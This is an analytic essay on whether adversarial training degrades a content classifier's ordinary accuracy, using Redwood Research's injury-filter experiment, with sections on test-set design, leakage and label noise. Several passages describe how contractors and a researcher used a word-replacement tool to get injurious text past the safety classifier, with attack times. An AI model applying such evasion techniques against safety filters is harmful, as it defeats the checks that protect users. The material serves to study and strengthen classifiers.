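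The last column is the share of finished outputs that still contain an injury. It is not simply the share of accepted test snippets that are injurious. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of the sentences that follow a breakfast scene and 10% of those that follow a sword fight. A pile of accepted snippets will then hold nine breakfasts for every fight, although the working system has to produce one sentence for each. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by drawing 100 extra sentences for each prompt $x$, measuring the share $\hat{p}(x)$ that the classifier accepted, and weighting the prompt by $w(x) = 1/\hat{p}(x)$. With $A$ for the set of accepted test snippets, and $c(x,y)$ equal to 1 if sentence $y$ is injurious and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

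$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)\, c(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)}.$$

Without weighting, the baseline's share would be 2 out of roughly 72,700 accepted snippets, or 0.0028%, so the correction made little difference. All four confidence intervals start at zero, and the baseline's runs up to 0.007%. The researchers warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, since a single missed injury after a heavily weighted prompt could raise the estimate a lot.

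Ziegler and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not affect in-distribution performance. For misses, the evidence is a comparison of four counts: two, three, two and two. These misses involve only four distinct snippets, and Ziegler and colleagues judge just one of them to be a clear-cut injury. The baseline already made so few mistakes at this threshold that there was almost nothing to compare.

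The ROC curves are better evidence. They cover 20 thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, and at the higher thresholds the classifiers miss many more injuries, so a difference would be easier to see. The later classifiers' curves look no worse than the baseline's, but this comparison is by eye and the curves have no error bars.

The false positive rates (FPRs) are measured more precisely than the misses, because they are based on 97,586 harmless snippets. The classifier trained with paraphrases flagged about 2,200 more of these than the baseline, and the final classifier flagged about 1,000 fewer than the baseline. If borderline attacks made the filter flag more harmless snippets, the FPR should have risen most in the last round, where the share of injurious snippets was highest, but it fell below the baseline's. The differences may reflect the thresholds more than the training, since the researchers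 set each threshold from noisy quality ratings and not to match the FPRs.

One figure got worse in the final quality check. Out of 5,000 prompts, the number that yielded no acceptable sentence within 100 draws rose from 4 with the baseline to 9 with the paraphrase classifier and 13 with the final classifier. Some of these prompts make an injury nearly inevitable (one ends with a man collapsing under thousands of volts), but the list for the paraphrase classifier also includes a potion recipe and a man fishing. The numbers are tiny and the effect on average quality was negligible, but the increase could mean that the later classifiers had become too strict about a few kinds of scene.

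### How much robustness the training bought

To measure robustness, contractors used the editing tool to attack all four finished classifiers over 14 days. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one it was. An attack succeeded only if the snippet scored below the threshold, this time the strict one of about 0.002, and other contractors confirmed that it was injurious.

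With the tool, a successful attack took an average of 13 minutes against the baseline and 26 against the final classifier. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, according to the latest version of the paper. The abstract of the conference version, by Ziegler and colleagues, gives the same times with the tool but describes the increase without it as a tripling. The later figure is safer to use, and it means the time about doubled with or without the tool.

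The researchers also tested each classifier on the attacks written against the others. The final classifier caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions, while attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Its remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be mostly old ones rather than faults the training introduced, which modestly supports the claim that the training did no harm.

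The gain also cannot come simply from scores rising on all text, because the quality requirement would then have forced the threshold up too.

But the gain is small in absolute terms, because someone with the tool can still get an injury past the final classifier in less than half an hour. The test also used the same kinds of attacks as the training data, so the doubling may not hold for other kinds.

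### An already hardened baseline, and the best of 25 runs

Ziegler and colleagues trained all four classifiers, including the baseline, with scale-invariant fine-tuning, which slightly perturbs the model's inputs during training to make it more robust. This method belongs to the same family as the embedding methods that Zhu and colleagues tested. Any effect of these perturbations on ordinary accuracy is present in all four classifiers and cancels out of the comparison. The experiment therefore measures how adding attacks in words affects the ordinary accuracy of a classifier that already had one form of adversarial training. It doesn't measure the combined effect of both forms compared with plain fine-tuning.

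Each of the four models was also the best of 25 training runs. For each version of the training data, the researchers trained models with five learning rates and five random seeds, and kept the one with the lowest FNR on validation data. For this step they used a provisional threshold, which limited how far filtering could shift the generator's output. Picking the best of 25 is a sensible way to get a good filter, but a poor way to measure an average effect. If adversarial training had made the typical run slightly worse, or made results vary more between runs, the best run could still look as good as before.

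The validation data mixed ordinary and adversarial snippets. If the researchers also used this mix to select the baseline, as the description suggests, they chose the supposedly untreated classifier partly for how well it resisted attacks.

Each version has only one finished model, so we can't tell how much the results would change with another seed. The narrow intervals around the FPRs reflect only the choice of test snippets. Two baselines trained with different seeds might differ by a percentage point or two, which would be enough to explain the FPR differences in the table.

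### Redwood's reassessment

A few months after the first announcement, Redwood Research published a much less positive account. The project had aimed for a filter with no findable failures and "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random story text. Redwood wrote that the announcement's tone had been too positive, and added a note to it saying so.

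Redwood Research's most important new result was that the classifiers had hardly learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets harmless, although most tool-assisted snippets in the training set were injurious. Redwood Research thinks the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

This can be true even though attack times doubled. At a threshold of 0.18%, an attack whose score rises from 0.1% before training to 0.3% afterwards is now caught, though the classifier still gives it a 99.7% chance of being harmless. Training may have produced only small increases like this one, which can be enough for rejection when the threshold is so close to zero.

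Redwood Research suspects that much of the classifier's apparent gain came from detecting signs of the attack tool, whose word-by-word replacements produce rather strange prose, without getting better at recognizing injuries in general. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

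Several choices had kept the training weak. Contractors had instructions to lower the score as far as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they drifted towards borderline cases, and the training data contained few blatant injuries in disguise. They also reused simple tricks, which kept working for longer than they should have because the researchers updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks.

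The tool was also less powerful than it first appeared. In an informal trial, one contractor found an attack every 20 minutes with word suggestions and only one attack in 3.5 hours without them, a tenfold difference. Later timings with more contractors imply that they found attacks only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with the tool.

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his conversation with Filan. He added that, in hindsight, it was not very surprising that the attacks brought no improvement on normal text.

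### Should anyone have expected a cost?

Probably not one that this experiment could detect. The training changed the classifiers too little.

The final classifier trained on 11.4% fewer story snippets than the baseline. On the rough assumption that error falls with the square root of the amount of training data, this reduction alone would raise error by about 6%, taking the expected number of misses from two to 2.1. The remaining 147,300 snippets were plentiful and varied, and Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis suggests that extra examples do least harm under those conditions.

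In the image experiments with double-digit accuracy losses, the network was trained on newly attacked images throughout. In the injury-filter experiment, the attacks were a minority of the training data, many were harmless snippets that the filter had already classified correctly, and the classifier failed to fit the rest. Training that barely changes a classifier's scores on its own training examples is unlikely to change its scores on other data much.

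The experiment supports the limited claim that a developer can get a modest gain in robustness, without an obvious loss on ordinary text, by replacing a tenth of a large training set with written attacks and picking the best of many runs. It is weak evidence that training strong enough to make a filter hard to fool would also avoid such a loss.

Stronger adversarial training might raise or lower accuracy on ordinary text. A larger model that closely fitted thousands of borderline attacks might start to flag harmless text that resembles them. But Redwood Research expects that with frequent retraining, attacks with telltale signs would stop working, and contractors would have to write attacks that look just like ordinary stories. A classifier that learned to catch those might also miss fewer injuries in ordinary text.

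## Building a held-out set that matches deployment

A developer needs a held-out set to check whether adversarial training has damaged their filter, because they can't determine this from other filters' results. A held-out set is a collection of labelled examples that are not used in training or tuning. The filter's error rates on this set apply to ordinary use only if the examples resemble the inputs that the filter ordinarily gets.

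### Defining the population

The developer first has to decide what counts as one input and where the inputs come from. Ziegler and colleagues specified both for the injury filter. They stripped authors' notes from the stories, picked a random four-sentence passage of at most 1,200 characters, and discarded it if it was not in English or had hardly any letters. Then they replaced the last sentence with one from their generator. The replacement matters because the filter is meant for generated sentences, and its error rates on human-written ones could be very different.

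The inputs should also be collected before any filter has acted on them. Suppose a company's logs keep only the messages that its old filter let through. On a test set from those logs, the old filter has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100%, whatever its real quality, because it flagged none of those messages. A new filter would look worse on false positives and better on false negatives, even if it were equally accurate.

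Small choices in assembling a test set can change the results a lot. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took candidate photographs from the same website and a similar period, and asked at least ten crowdworkers per image whether it showed the class in question. From this pool they made three test sets that differed only in the share of workers who had to say yes.

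| How they chose images | Average share of workers saying yes | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% said yes | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets were checked by hand for wrong labels, so the 14-point spread comes from how clear the images are. Similarly, a developer who drops every message that labellers find difficult will end up with a test set that is easier than the real traffic.

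Even the matched images turned out to be less clear than ImageNet's. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear an image is. Most of the candidate photographs were less clear than ImageNet's, so a high score often overstated a candidate's clarity. When they showed each image to 40 workers, scores averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The same problem would affect a developer who imitates live traffic by matching a noisy quantity, such as an old filter's score, but sampling the traffic directly avoids it.

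Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed on the new test set, although their accuracies did. New accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, and a network adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method fell almost exactly on this line. Because the slope is above 1, gaps between models are wider on the new test set. By this formula, two networks with 96% and 87% accuracy on the original images would score about 90% and 74% on the new ones, so a nine-point loss of accuracy from adversarial training would become a 15-point loss. An imperfect test set may therefore show the correct direction of a change but misstate its size.

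### Drawing the examples

The simplest design is to draw inputs at random and label all of them. Ziegler and colleagues did this for their 100,033 test snippets, of which 2.4% were injurious. In their original training set, which they had enriched with violent passages, the share was 10%.

Testing on data like the training data would have distorted any measurement that depends on the base rate. With the baseline filter's FNR and FPR, about 9% of flags are correct when 2.4% of snippets are injurious, but 30% would be correct if 10% of snippets were injurious.

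FNR and FPR don't depend on the base rate, but they do depend on which positives and negatives are in the set. A set built by searching for weapons would contain mostly fight scenes. More of its positives would be injuries that a reader would expect, which are probably easier to catch, and its negatives would include many violent scenes without an injury, which probably cause more false alarms than quiet scenes such as breakfast. The measured FNR would therefore be too low and the FPR too high. The four injuries that the filters missed on the real test set support this, since only one follows a fight. In the others, characters talk over a beer, sigh about someone called Alex who died, or mention an old teacher.

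Enrichment can also hide a regression. Suppose 60% of positives in ordinary text are obvious and a filter misses 1% of them, while the other 40% are subtle and it misses 10%. Its FNR is 4.6%. After adversarial training, it still misses 1% of the obvious positives but now misses 15% of the subtle ones, so its FNR rises to 6.6%. On an enriched set where 90% of positives are obvious, its FNR would rise from 1.9% to 2.4%, an increase only a quarter as large.

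Random sampling is expensive when positives are rare, so a developer may prefer to label some kinds of input more often than others. This is safe if the chance of selecting each input is known. Let $\pi_i$ be that chance for input $i$, let $p_i$ be 1 if the input is a positive and 0 otherwise, and let $m_i$ be 1 if it is a positive that the filter missed. Each labelled input then stands for $1/\pi_i$ inputs in the traffic, and

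$$\widehat{\text{FNR}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i p_i/\pi_i}.$$

For example, suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages. Reviewers label all 1,000, plus a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged ones. They find 400 positives among the flagged messages and one in the unflagged sample. Each message in that sample represents 99 unflagged messages, so the one miss counts as 99, and the estimated FNR is 99/499, or about 20%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 1/401, or 0.25%.

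*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to monitor classifiers in use, and shows that the estimate is unbiased if every input that could be an error has some chance of selection. A keyword search fails this condition because a passage that matches no keyword has no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for its absence. Choosing the selection chances well can also save many labels, as a later section explains.

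### Duplicates and shared sources

If a test message also appears in the training data, the classifier may get it right from memory. Such leaks are common. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found duplicates in 18 of 20 widely used social-media datasets, with the highest rates usually in those collected by keyword. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that in one public set of brain scans, 22.3% of test images are byte-for-byte identical to a training image.

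Overlap between training and test data inflates scores more on some datasets than on others. Mu and colleagues removed from the training data every post that was identical or nearly identical to a test post, without changing the test set. On a small set of 818 rumours from Twitter, F1 fell from 62.6 to 43.0. On five sets of offensive messages, the largest fall was 1.2 points, and one score rose by 2.0.

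Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower the scores by itself. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a single trained model on two groups of test images, those with a near-duplicate in the training data and those without. On the published splits of two datasets, the model was 16 and 22 points more accurate on the first group. Some of that gap may exist because images with many similar copies are easier to classify.

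It is better to keep duplicates within the test set, either as separate copies or as one copy with a recorded count. If 500 users send the same message, the filter has to classify it 500 times, so deleting 499 copies would change the population being tested. Messages that appear in both the training and test data should be deleted only from the training data. Any confidence interval should treat the copies of a message as one group, because they are not independent.

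Leaks between the training and held-out sets can bias a comparison of two classifiers, because one may benefit more than the other. If a developer removes ordinary examples to make room for attacks, as Ziegler and colleagues did, the old classifier will have been trained on more of the leaked text than the new one, and adversarial training will appear to reduce accuracy on ordinary data more than it does.

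Related items can leak information between the training and test sets even when they aren't duplicates. Messages from one conversation share a topic, and messages from one user share habits of spelling and phrasing. Assigning each conversation, user or story entirely to one set prevents this. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series, and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. Duplicates were the cause in 17 and shared sources in 24. In one dataset of hand movements, recordings of the same five people appear in both sets.

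The held-out set should differ from the training data in the ways that deployment data will. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 public datasets. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could get the answer right by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. For a filter that will stay on one chat site, holding out users and conversations is reasonable. A filter about to move to a new site needs a test set from that site, and a mixture of public datasets is a poor substitute for either kind of test set.

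Ziegler and colleagues' sampling procedure doesn't keep all the snippets from one story on the same side of the train/test split. This probably has little effect because their archive was about 300 GB. If the average story has 50,000 characters, the archive would hold about six million stories, and only about 3% of test snippets would share a story with one of the 166,210 training snippets.

They had one leak, caused by a bug in the attack tool that put 15 rewritten validation snippets into the training set. They found it after training the final classifiers. Correcting it did not change which models they selected, and the test set was unaffected. A search for exact duplicates would have missed these snippets because the contractors had changed the words. Adversarial training produces a lot of such material, so each rewrite or paraphrase should be stored with a record of its original and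 assigned to the same split as that original.

### Sealing the set

The developer should not look at the test results until the classifiers and their thresholds are final. A threshold tuned to give exactly a 1% false positive rate on the test set will usually give a slightly different rate on other data. Ziegler and colleagues used validation data to choose their models and a separate set of quality comparisons to choose their thresholds.

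Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a held-out set can become after repeated use. They generated 10,000 examples each for training and held-out sets, giving every example 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. An imaginary analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in both sets, picked the 500 strongest in the training set, and combined them by majority vote. Each feature matched the held-out labels slightly more than half the time by luck, and combining all 500 produced a reported accuracy of over 63%.

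Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's error rate.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set.
4. If not, it returns the held-out value with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

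The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of deductions from the budget grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that an analyst who explores freely will propose many bad ideas and soon use up the budget.

Scale is also a problem for a filter with very few misses. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues counted values within about four percentage points of each other as close, but one extra miss among the injury filter's 2,447 positives changes the FNR by only 0.04 points.

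In practice, reuse has done less harm than this theory allows. Researchers had tuned models against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, yet the newest models' lead over older ones grew on the new test sets of Recht and colleagues. That lead should have shrunk a lot if researchers had mostly been fitting the original images. Recht and colleagues caution that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

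That reassurance applies to accuracy figures based on hundreds or thousands of errors, but the injury filter's FNR is based on only two or three. A developer who reads those misses and adds a few similar sentences to the training data could bring the measured FNR to zero with almost no effect on the real one. The four missed snippets are published in the paper, so anyone who builds a later filter after reading them would need a new test set.

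### When the filter changes what it sees

The injury filter makes the generator retry until a sentence passes, so prompts whose sentences are often rejected make up a larger share of the final output than of the accepted test snippets. Suppose half of all prompts are breakfast scenes, where the filter accepts 90% of sentences and one in 1,000 of the accepted sentences contains an injury. The other half are fights, where it accepts 10% and one in 100 of those contains an injury. In a test set made without retries, accepted breakfast sentences outnumber accepted fight sentences nine to one, and 0.19% of accepted sentences contain an injury. The deployed system produces one sentence for every prompt, so breakfasts and fights appear equally often and 0.55% of its output contains an injury.

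Ziegler and colleagues' correction for this, which weights each prompt by one over its acceptance probability, follows from how the system works. Let $G(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator writes sentence $y$ after prompt $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if not. The acceptance probability for the prompt is

$$p(x) = \sum_y G(y \mid x)\, a(x,y).$$

If the generator keeps trying until a sentence passes, an acceptable sentence $y$ comes out with probability $G(y \mid x)/p(x)$. With $c(x,y)$ equal to 1 for an injurious sentence and 0 otherwise, the failure rate over all prompts is

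$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y G(y \mid x)\, \frac{a(x,y)\, c(x,y)}{p(x)}\right].$$

An unselected test set already contains prompts and sentences in the proportions given by $\mathbb{E}_x$ and $G$. So it's enough to weight each accepted snippet by $1/p(x)$, then divide the total weight of the accepted snippets that contain an injury by the total weight of all accepted snippets. We can estimate $p(x)$ from the 100 extra sentences that Ziegler and colleagues drew for each prompt.

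The estimates were 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs for the baseline (95% interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 for the final classifier (0 to 5.6), so the intervals overlap almost completely. Given the baseline's estimate, its two misses must have had a combined weight of only about three, so both followed fairly easy prompts. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 100 per 100,000, far outside either interval.

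The estimate is also slightly biased, because the real system stops after 100 attempts and the exact weight is therefore $(1-(1-p)^{100})/p$. For a prompt with an acceptance probability of 1%, the exact weight is 63, while the simple formula gives 100. The bias has little effect on prompts where the filter accepts at least one sentence in ten. Estimating $p$ is also hard when the acceptance probability is 1%, because 100 samples will include no accepted sentence more than a third of the time.

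A filter on messages from people can have a similar effect. Someone whose message is blocked may rephrase it and try again, so traffic after launch will contain more borderline messages than a test set collected before launch.

### Drift and silent trials

Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as new slang, topics and users. If an old filter had an FNR of 2% in January and its replacement has 3% in June, a change in the messages may have caused the increase. The two filters should therefore be compared on the same recent inputs. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that the distribution may drift, and label a small sample from a fresh batch at regular intervals. Taking the test inputs from a later period than the training inputs also helps, because the filter will always classify messages newer than those it was trained on.

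Live traffic is the closest match to deployment. In a silent trial, the new filter scores that traffic alongside the old one but cannot block anything, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment of its newer classifiers.

Even before anyone labels a message, a silent trial can limit how much false alarms and misses could have risen. Suppose that out of a million messages, the old filter flags 500 and the new one would flag 800, including 450 of the same ones. The new filter then adds 350 flags and drops 50. Any new false alarms are among the 350 and any new misses are among the 50, so false alarms have risen by at most 350 and misses by at most 50. Reviewers can then read those 400 messages to find out what changed.

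The trial can't reveal positives that both filters miss, so it doesn't measure the FNR. It also leaves out the effects of blocking. A silent injury filter would never make the generator try again, so it would flag roughly 25% of snippets, the rate at which the classifiers rejected random snippets, rather than the 50–60% they rejected in operation.

### Keeping attacks in a separate set

Attacks should have their own test set, with error rates reported separately. Ziegler and colleagues had such a set, with 1,584 tool-assisted rewrites, 84% of them injurious. Adding these to the ordinary test set would have made attacks about 35% of all positives, a proportion that depends on how long the contractors worked, not on how common attacks are in real use.

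The mixture would also bias the comparison against whichever classifier the contractors were attacking. Their tool accepted a rewrite only if it got past the target classifier, so that classifier's FNR on the attacks aimed at it is 100%. If a quarter of the rewrites targeted the baseline, its FNR on the combined set would be at least 9%, compared with 0.08% on ordinary text. Later classifiers catch many of those attacks, so they would look far better than the baseline. If one of them also missed 20 ordinary injuries instead of two, its combined FNR would rise by only half a percentage point, and the gain on attacks would easily hide that increase.

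## Labelling the set and resolving disagreements

Once the developer has drawn the test inputs, people must label each one as positive or negative, and some labels will be wrong. When positives are rare, even a tiny share of wrong labels can produce more apparent misses than the filter's own mistakes.

### How wrong labels distort the two rates

Let $\alpha$ be the share of negatives that labellers wrongly mark as positive, and $\beta$ the share of positives that they wrongly mark as negative. As before, $b$ is the base rate. If the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, the measured FNR is

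$$\text{FNR}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{b(1-\beta)\,\text{FNR} + (1-b)\,\alpha\,(1-\text{FPR})}{b(1-\beta) + (1-b)\,\alpha}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the number of real misses. The second is the number of harmless inputs mislabelled as harmful, which the test counts as misses even though the filter is right not to flag them.

Suppose a filter much like the injury filter has a true FNR of 0.1% and an FPR of 25% on data with a base rate of 2.4%. Labellers find every positive but wrongly mark 0.1% of negatives as positive. Among 100,000 inputs there are 2,400 positives, of which the filter misses 2.4 on average. Labellers also mark about 98 negatives as positive. The filter flags a quarter of those, and the other 73 are counted as misses. The measured FNR is 75.6/2,497.6, or 3.0%, 30 times the true rate.

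With labels like these, even a serious regression would barely change the measured FNR. If adversarial training doubled the true FNR to 0.2%, the measured FNR would go from 3.03% to 3.12%. A filter's false positives also lower its measured FNR, because a filter that flags more harmless text also flags more of the harmless text mislabelled as harmful. The FPRs of the four injury classifiers ranged from 24.5% to 27.8%. That difference alone would give the classifier with the lowest FPR about three more apparent misses than the one with the highest, which is more than all of its real misses.

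The measured FPR hardly changes when labellers overlook positives. If they overlooked 10% of them, 240 injuries would be labelled negative, and the measured FPR would be 25.2% instead of 25%. The measured FNR isn't biased either, as long as labellers overlook positives at random. But if they tend to overlook the same positives as the filter, the measured FNR will be too low, because those misses aren't counted.

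Work on other uses of rare labels has found a similar asymmetry. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses language models to estimate how common rare rule violations are on a platform. As violations get rarer, the relative error from wrong positive labels grows proportionally, while the relative error from overlooked violations stays the same. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns statistical regression, examines bias in estimates of a treatment's effect. If 3% of cases truly belong to the treated class, it takes about 33 overlooked cases to cause as much bias as one wrongly included case.

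When misses are this rare, testers need correct labels, because subtracting the expected labelling error afterwards is too imprecise. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes this kind of subtraction for prevalence. If a share $\theta_L$ of inputs has a positive label, and labellers catch a share $r$ of positives and wrongly mark a share $f$ of negatives, the corrected prevalence is $(\theta_L - f)/(r - f)$. Applying the same idea to the misses above gives 75.6 − 73.2 = 2.4, which is correct on average. But a count of about 76 varies by chance by roughly 17 in either direction, so the result could be anywhere from zero to 19. The testers would also need to know $\alpha$ very precisely. Checking 10,000 negatives would turn up about ten wrong labels, which leaves $\alpha$ uncertain by more than half its value.

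### Votes, auditors and discussion

The simplest way to get better labels is to ask several people and take the majority. If three labellers each miss 20% of positives independently, their majority misses 10.4%. This works only when each labeller is right more often than not, because if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%.

Miss rates that high do occur when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of positives when positives were less common. In one condition, where 10% of items were positive, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding more judgments did not lower the crowd's miss rate, though it lowered error rates in almost all the other conditions. Injuries in a story may be easier to spot than what those labellers were looking for, but at 2.4% they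 are also rarer. A developer could slip in known positives to keep labellers alert, but in the experiments false alarms rose with the share of positives, and false alarms inflate the measured FNR.

An alternative is to collect two labels for each example and a third only if they differ. The outcome is the same as a majority of three, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. For the injury filter's test set, this takes about 200,500 labels instead of 300,100. If a trusted auditor gives the third label instead of another ordinary labeller, the labels improve only on the disputed examples.

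Discussion between experts is slower than a vote, but it can find positives that a vote would miss. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone, then discussed every one on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote had caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion. Each specialist had a false positive rate of about 1%.

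The majority's 88.1% is about what three graders with those individual rates would reach if their mistakes were independent. On the same assumption, all three would have missed about 1% of the diseased cases. The graders would not have discussed these cases, because they agreed on them.

Many of the disputes had mundane causes, such as dust on the lens that looked like a tiny lesion. Others came from vague boundaries between grades, and the specialists resolved many of these by agreeing on sharper definitions. A developer can likewise use early disputes to improve the written instructions before most of the labelling starts.

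Better labels also made a real difference between classifiers easier to see. Krause and colleagues gave their classifier sharper images. Measured against the adjudicated grades, its area under the ROC curve for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984, but measured against the majority vote, it rose by only about 0.01. Noisy labels could hide a loss of accuracy from adversarial training in the same way.

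### Weighting labellers by their estimated reliability

A majority vote treats all labellers as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each labeller's error rates from the pattern of answers, without needing to know the true labels.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same 1,000 messages. Ann is careful, and the other two are in a hurry. The method runs as follows:

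1. Take the majority vote as a first guess. Here 62 messages have at least two "yes" votes.
2. Treat that guess as the truth and compute each person's error rates. Ann appears to miss 2 of the 62 positives and wrongly flag 22 of the 938 negatives. Ben and Cara each appear to miss 20 positives and wrongly flag 3 negatives.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each message is positive. For a message that only Ann flagged, it is
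$$\frac{0.062 \times 0.968 \times 0.323^2}{0.062 \times 0.968 \times 0.323^2 + 0.938 \times 0.0235 \times 0.997^2} \approx 0.22.$$
4. Recompute the error rates, counting each such message as 0.22 of a positive, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

| Who said "yes" | Messages | Majority vote | Probability of being positive, first round | Probability, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | Positive | over 99% | over 99% |
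| Ann and one other | 40 | Positive | 99% | over 99% |
| Ben and Cara only | 2 | Positive | 99% | over 99% |
| Ann only | 22 | Negative | 22% | 91% |
| Ben only or Cara only | 6 | Negative | 13% | 67% |
| Nobody | 910 | Negative | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The final estimate is 88 positives, compared with 62 by majority vote. The estimate is higher because Ben and Cara each seem to miss half of all positives. For example, Ben flagged only 20 of the 40 messages that Ann and Cara both flagged. If Ben and Cara miss positives independently, they will both miss a quarter of those Ann correctly flags. At least one of them flagged 60 of the positives Ann found, so she should have found another 20 that neither of them flagged.

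That reasoning holds only if the labellers make mistakes independently. Ann may misread some kind of sarcastic message, making all 22 of her lone votes wrong, and the data can't rule this out. The model has seven unknowns (a base rate and two error rates per person), and the eight possible voting patterns supply seven independent counts, so it fits this table perfectly whether or not its assumption is true. The FDA, the US medical regulator, raises this problem for latent class models, the wider family that includes Dawid–Skene, in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates, so the FDA recommends reporting results under several of them. With only two labels per example, the problem is worse, because there are five unknowns and only three independent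 counts.

### The injury filter's test labels

Ziegler and colleagues used more than 100 labellers, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each had to match the researchers' answers on ten snippets before starting, and nobody knew which source a snippet came from. Most training snippets got one label, while every test snippet got two, with a more trusted auditor settling disagreements. The two labels disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary test snippets (0.391%).

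That rate is low mainly because most snippets are obviously harmless. The set has 391 disputes and 2,447 injuries, or 16 disputes for every 100 injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, 26 times the share in this set. If 84% of the adversarial snippets were injurious, as in the final attack set, there were about 12 disputes for every 100 injuries, fewer than in this set.

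Double labelling can't reveal injuries that both labellers overlooked, but the disputes allow a rough estimate. Suppose that there are $N$ real injuries and that each labeller independently misses a share $q$ of them. Both then flag $(1-q)^2N$, exactly one flags $2q(1-q)N$, and neither flags $q^2N$. If all 391 disputes concerned real injuries, both labellers flagged the other 2,056, and the number that neither flagged is

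$$q^2N = \frac{(391/2)^2}{2{,}056} \approx 19.$$

The whole comparison depends on only two or three recorded misses per classifier, so this hidden group could be several times larger.

Some of the disputes were surely false alarms by one labeller, which would lower the estimate. If half concerned real injuries, both labellers would have missed about four. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) applies similar reasoning to errors in databases and shows how sensitive such estimates are to false alarms. In a simulation with 100 real errors, workers found 83, and the method estimated that about 17 remained. When workers also had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a clean record, the method overestimated the total by more than 30%.

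However, the labellers' mistakes were probably not independent, because a passing mention of someone long dead is easier for anyone to miss than a stabbing. If all 391 disputes came from subtle injuries that each labeller misses half the time, both labellers would have missed about 196 injuries. The 391 disputes are therefore consistent with anything from almost no injuries missed by both labellers to about 200.

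Hidden injuries change the FNR only if the filter missed them too. Those it flagged add slightly to the roughly 25,000 false positives. But subtle text is presumably hard for the filter as well. If it had missed three of 19 hidden injuries, its true count would be five misses instead of two. An adversarially trained classifier could also have become worse on this kind of text without the test showing it.

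The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless snippet "injurious", seems to have been rare. If the mislabelled snippets were typical harmless text, about three-quarters of them would have counted as misses, but there were hardly any misses. The mistake could still be common among violent-looking snippets, because the filter flags those anyway.

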